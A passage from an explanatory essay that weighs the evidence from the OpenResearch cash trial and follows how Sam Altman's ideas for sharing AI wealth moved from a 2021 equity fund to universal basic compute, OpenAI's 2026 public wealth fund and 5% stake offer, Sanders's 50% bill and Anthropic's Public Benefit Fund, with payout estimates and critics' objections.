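*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. The parents also reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, perhaps because they were watching more carefully. The children did no better at school. A separate paper by Broockman and others on the team found no effect on political views or participation.

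### Why both sides claimed the results

Vivalt and colleagues write that their results "provide support for both sides of this debate." Opponents can point to the fall in work and the lack of lasting gains in health, wealth or job quality. South Dakota, Idaho, Iowa and Arkansas had already stopped local governments from running such programs, arguing that they waste tax money and discourage work. Supporters can reply that almost everyone who would have worked without the money kept working. Luke Shaefer, who helps run a cash program in Flint, Michigan, told The 19th that it was hard to see the effects on employment as "anything but modest".

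Much of this disagreement is about values. If a parent gives up a night shift to spend the evening at home, an economist measuring output records a loss, though the parent chose to stay home and may be better off. Vivalt and colleagues argue that policymakers should take that choice seriously.

Other pilots have kept the factual dispute going. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, covers 30 randomized American pilots. They raised employment by 0.8 points on average, but only four had at least 500 recipients. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) goes further and argues that cash strengthens employment. The group, which supports guaranteed income, found a substantial rise in full-time work in nearly 60% of programs.

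In the OpenResearch trial, employment rose among the people who received $1,000 a month, but it rose more among those who received $50. Without the $50 group for comparison, the larger payments would have seemed to increase work. A rise in employment during a program is weak evidence that the program caused it, especially when the economy is recovering from a pandemic. On the question of work, a large trial with response rates above 95% deserves more weight than a count of programs, some of which had no randomly assigned comparison group.

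### What the trial can show about Altman's fund

The trial is good evidence that young adults on low incomes mostly keep working when they receive $1,000 a month, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent payment. People who know that the money will end have reason to save it and keep their jobs. Under a standard economic model, recipients would have saved about 90% of the money. They spent nearly all of it, so a permanent payment might not change their spending much. It could still change decisions that depend on many years of income, such as when to retire or whether to train for a career.

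Altman's fund would also reach far more people. The trial paid one adult per household, while the fund would pay both members of a couple, who would probably cut their work hours more as a result. The fund would also pay richer people, and participants in the trial with higher incomes seemed to reduce their earnings more. Paying every adult in the country might raise rents, an effect that payments to 1,000 people across 19 counties were too small to produce noticeably. Donors funded the trial, so it could not show how companies and landowners would respond to Altman's taxes.

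The largest gap is that the trial didn't test how the payments would work for people who lose their jobs to AI. Participants could choose whether to work, and wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly at the time. Someone whose occupation AI has eliminated doesn't have that choice. The $12,000 a year was about a third of the comparison group's average individual income, so it would cushion the loss of a job but not replace the lost wages. If AI did most of the work, a small drop in people's willingness to work would also matter much less.

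OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024) reports that $1,000 a month could not solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the high cost of housing. This result fits Altman's 2021 warning that redistribution alone would not be enough if costs kept rising.

### Work as a contribution

Daniel Susskind, an economist who studies the future of work, raised a different objection at the 2022 seminar. He argued that people feel solidarity with one another partly because they believe everyone is doing their share through their work and taxes. A basic income, or a share in the nation's companies, gives people money without giving them a way to contribute. Susskind called this the "contribution problem" and said economists spend too little time on it.

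Altman, who by 2026 had lost confidence in basic income, agreed strongly. He said basic income was only half the solution and that "universal basic meaning" mattered as much or more. He hoped AI would help people make art, games and useful things for their communities, even if this didn't look like today's work. He also imagined many people helping to train AI and decide what values it should have.

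Gale suggested adding a wage subsidy, in which the government tops up the pay of people who work. He had earlier given the example of a worker on $10 an hour who would get twice that again from the government. He also mentioned a job guarantee, but thought that requiring people to work would be "a little more Orwellian" and that the payment would no longer be universal.

Gale's subsidy would keep more people in work, but only while employers still want to hire them. He said he didn't know what to do if labor income fell to zero. Altman's answer would still apply then, but he offered no evidence that people would use their time as he hoped. In the trial, recipients gained an hour or two a week and spent most of it on leisure. That is too little time to show what people would do without jobs, and most recipients still had one. They also spent about 26% more than the comparison group on helping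 others financially, mostly relatives, a contribution that employment figures don't measure. But Susskind also worried about whether other people would see them as contributing, and the researchers did not ask recipients' neighbors about this.

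## How have Altman's proposals changed since 2021, and how have others responded?

Altman still wants everyone to own part of the AI economy, as he did in 2021. He first proposed giving people company shares and land revenue, then computing power, and then a stake in a national investment fund.

### Computing power instead of cash

In May 2024, two months before the first results of the cash trial came out, Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast that people might receive computing power instead of money. Under universal basic compute, everyone would get a share of the capacity that runs a future AI model, which they could use, sell or give away, for example to cancer researchers. He liked the idea because, unlike a monthly payment, it would give people ownership of part of what makes the economy productive.

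Someone who has lost a job and owes rent would have to sell the slice for cash. How much they would get depends on what a slice is, which Altman didn't define. If it were a fixed amount of AI work, its price would fall quickly. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye measured, work that sells for $1,000 today would sell for $77 in a year and about $6 in two. A fixed percentage of all capacity should hold its value better, since companies keep building more, but somebody has to pay for what they build. Furman's figure of $840 billion a year for data centers and their equipment comes to about $3,400 per American adult. If capacity is worth roughly what it costs, giving away a fifth of it would provide under $700 a year per adult.

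In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, the idea became a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. Altman feared that the balance of power between capital and labor could easily be upset, and that this might call for early action. But he also thought that making AI as cheap as possible might be enough. Cheap AI helps people who have a use for it, but it doesn't give them an income. Altman also expected the price of land to rise, perhaps even more dramatically than other prices fell, but he didn't mention the land tax he had proposed in 2021 to address that problem.

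In July 2025, Altman discussed "universal extreme wealth" on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. He said he would want a share in whatever AI produces, not only a monthly check, because a share can grow and because people need some say over the future, which a dividend wouldn't give them. He suggested tradable AI capacity as one way to do this, which makes the idea much the same as his earlier universal basic compute.

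Altman also co-founded World, which launched as Worldcoin in 2023 and already operates worldwide. It scans people's irises to confirm that each is a unique human being, and in many countries it gives them cryptocurrency tokens for signing up. The tokens are worth whatever buyers will pay and don't entitle holders to a share of AI profits. Regulators in several countries have halted the scans over privacy.

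### The public wealth fund

In an April 2026 interview, Altman said he believed in basic income less than he once had and preferred collective ownership. The trial he helped fund can't be the whole reason for this change, because he proposed giving people shares in 2021 and had also proposed giving them computing power before the trial's results were out.

That month OpenAI published a 13-page paper on how governments should prepare for AI systems that outperform the smartest people. Its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people who would develop them. By June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses.

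The paper's best-known idea is a public wealth fund, which would be publicly managed and give its returns to citizens. The Decoder reported that it would hold long-term assets in both AI companies and the broader economy. Every citizen would have a stake, "including those not invested in financial markets", who make up roughly four in ten American adults. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* welcomed the plan as a way to broaden ownership of the AI economy.

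OpenAI did not specify how large the fund should be, who would choose its investments or who would vote its shares. *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week* reports that AI companies would supply part of the starting money but does not say who would supply the rest.

The fund's size matters more in this proposal than in the 2021 plan, because a wealth fund pays out only its returns. At a 4% payout, paying 250 million adults $13,500 a year each would require a fund of about $84 trillion, more than all listed American companies were worth at the end of 2025.

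OpenAI separately proposed relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income, according to *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence*. Payroll taxes pay for much of Social Security and Medicare, and they would shrink if AI replaced workers. The corporate income tax is an odd choice for Altman, who in 2021 preferred taxing shares because companies can hide their profits. OpenAI also suggested a levy on companies that cut their costs by replacing people with automated systems, often called a robot tax. Tax officials would have to decide what counts as replacement, which would be harder for a new firm that never hired bookkeepers than for one that dismissed ten.

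### The 5% offer

OpenAI had been discussing a fund with White House officials for more than a year before the talks became widely known. It proposed donating 1% to 5% of its shares so that taxpayers would not have to contribute money, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted far more. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, paid in shares that would go into a public fund. Altman asked to meet him in early June 2026, and they talked for nearly an hour. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, reported that Altman said he couldn't support 50% but wanted to work with Sanders on the general idea. That Friday, President Trump told reporters he liked the thought of something that "almost becomes a partnership with the American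 public". His administration already held stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in IBM, but there was no legal mechanism for a public stake in the AI companies (Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

The Financial Times reported at the start of July that OpenAI was in early talks about a plan under which it and other leading American AI companies would each give 5% of their shares to a government fund. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) added that Congress would probably have to approve such a deal, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it.

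OpenAI executives suggested modeling the fund on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. That model depends on having a large fund and a small population. Alaska's fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or over $100,000 each, and its 2025 dividend was $1,000.

No deal had followed by the autumn. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, a survey of AI companies' sharing plans published on 20 October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) listed nothing newer from OpenAI than the April fund idea and Altman's conversations with lawmakers from both parties. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, had separately committed $1 billion to expand its grantmaking. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and investors will want to know before then whether the government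 will receive 5% of the company.

### Anthropic's fund

Two days before that survey, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic announced a fund of its own. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, Anthropic's value would have to grow about fivefold for the commitment to reach 13%.

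Anthropic might use the fund for large donations to charities or for payments to "specific populations", and gave harm to workers from AI as an example of a problem the fund could address. It hasn't promised anything to the general public. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, the 5% intended for the fund was worth $75 billion, but the fund was still a plan. The company's seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

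The fund will be a limited-liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Unlike a private foundation, it won't have to pay out at least 5% of its endowment each year, and it can disclose less. It can also pay individuals directly, which would be difficult for a charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act now (Pollard and Grantham-Philips).

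### What the plans would pay

| Plan | Who pays | Compulsory? | What they pay | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (2021) | Large companies and private landowners | Yes | 2.5% of value every year, in shares from companies and cash from landowners | Every adult citizen, about $13,500 a year in cash and shares |
| Reported 5% offer (July 2026) | OpenAI, and other AI companies if they agree | No | 5% of shares | The public, through a government fund; no sum promised |
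| Sanders's bill (2026) | AI companies | Yes | A one-time 50% tax, in shares | The public, through a fund with a say in company decisions |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (October 2026) | Anthropic | No | 5% of shares, and possibly more as the company grows | Undecided; perhaps charities or particular groups |

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so 5% of it is worth $42.6 billion, or about $170 for each of 250 million adults. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each adult would get about $7 a year, about 1/2,000 of what Altman proposed in 2021.

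Most of that gap arises because the offer covers only OpenAI, while the 2021 calculation assumed companies and land worth $136 trillion, about 160 times OpenAI's value. The rest comes from the payout rate. A 2.5% levy, fully paid out, gives people 2.5% of the assets' value each year, while paying out 4% of a 5% stake gives them 0.2%. The 2021 figure also assumed ten years of growth, but even if OpenAI grew tenfold, the payment would be only about $70 a year.

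More donors would raise the payments a little. If Anthropic had also given 5% to the government fund at its November valuation, the two stakes together would pay each adult about $19 a year. A 50% stake in both companies, as under Sanders's plan, would pay about $190 a year, less than the cash trial paid in a week. None of these funds could replace a lost wage without several more companies of that size or extraordinary growth.

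Altman's proposals have kept the idea of ownership for everyone from 2021 to 2026, but they no longer include the land tax, the fixed rate or the promised sum. The land tax is the greatest loss, because economists had the fewest objections to it and it was the only part aimed at housing costs. The part of the plan that covers companies is also no longer compulsory. The 2021 proposal would have required Amazon to contribute shares, whereas OpenAI's rivals can now decline to join.

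### Objections to the 2026 plans

Several critics doubted that OpenAI meant its paper seriously. Tech Policy Press's *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* objected that the wealth fund would work through "vague mechanisms", while OpenAI was specific about wanting faster energy construction, investment credits and subsidies. It also argued that the poorer communities OpenAI said would benefit bear the most direct burdens of data centers. Others called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

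OpenAI responds that it offered a starting point for discussion. Altman also called his 2021 fund a conversation starter, but that proposal included a tax rate, a payment and a schedule. Publishing less detail five years later, with a large company's staff to help, does look more like positioning than policy. The 5% offer is harder to dismiss because $42.6 billion is a lot to spend on publicity, though OpenAI hasn't spent it yet.

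Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the plans would harm innovation. Any harm would depend heavily on whether companies expect to pay again. A public fund that owned 5% of OpenAI would bear 5% of the cost of each new data center and take 5% of the profit, so a project worth building before the gift would still be worth building after it. This is an advantage over Altman's annual levy. The same reasoning largely applies to a one-time 50% tax, but only if investors believe it will never be repeated, and people deciding whether to found the next AI company might reasonably suspect that it would be.

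A public stake would also make the government an owner of companies it regulates. Abdullahi (2026) raised this conflict in July in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The government was then reviewing new models for security risks, and the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners (NBC Palm Springs), whereas a shareholder would normally want the product on sale.

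The money would be a small temptation for the government. At a 4% annual return, the stake would yield $1.7 billion a year, about 0.03% of federal revenue. The political temptation is larger, because officials who had promised voters a dividend from AI would find it awkward to block a model's release, and a president who appointed the fund's managers could use them to pressure the company. Nonvoting shares would prevent that pressure, but officials would still find it awkward to block a release. Sanders sees public control as an advantage and chose a 50% stake to give the public decision-making power.

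Prospect made a related charge, that OpenAI is seeking political protection. The timing partly supports this, because the company was offering shares to an administration whose reviews could delay its products. But Altman proposed public ownership in 2021, long before any such reviews. The White House also restricted GPT-5.6 while the talks were under way, so if OpenAI was seeking protection, it had received little by July.

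Sanders objects that Altman's version is too small. After the two met, Sanders's spokesman, Jeremy Slevin, said Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points, which also included less election spending by the AI industry. Altman called the conversation "great" and said the two "obviously don't agree on everything" (Cappelletti and Kim). The numbers support Sanders's objection about size, but a 50% stake raises much harder questions about who would run the companies.

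Anthropic's fund has drawn similar complaints. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of the industry, accused the company of trying to win public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said it was hard to discuss because "it's all so abstract" (Pollard and Grantham-Philips).

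None of the plans for public funds specifies what people outside the United States would receive, a question raised at the 2022 seminar. OpenAI wrote in April that solutions "must ultimately be global" (The Decoder), yet its wealth fund would pay American citizens. Altman proposed a compute budget for everyone on Earth but never gave an amount. If 5% of OpenAI were divided among the world's 8 billion people, each person's share would be worth about $5.
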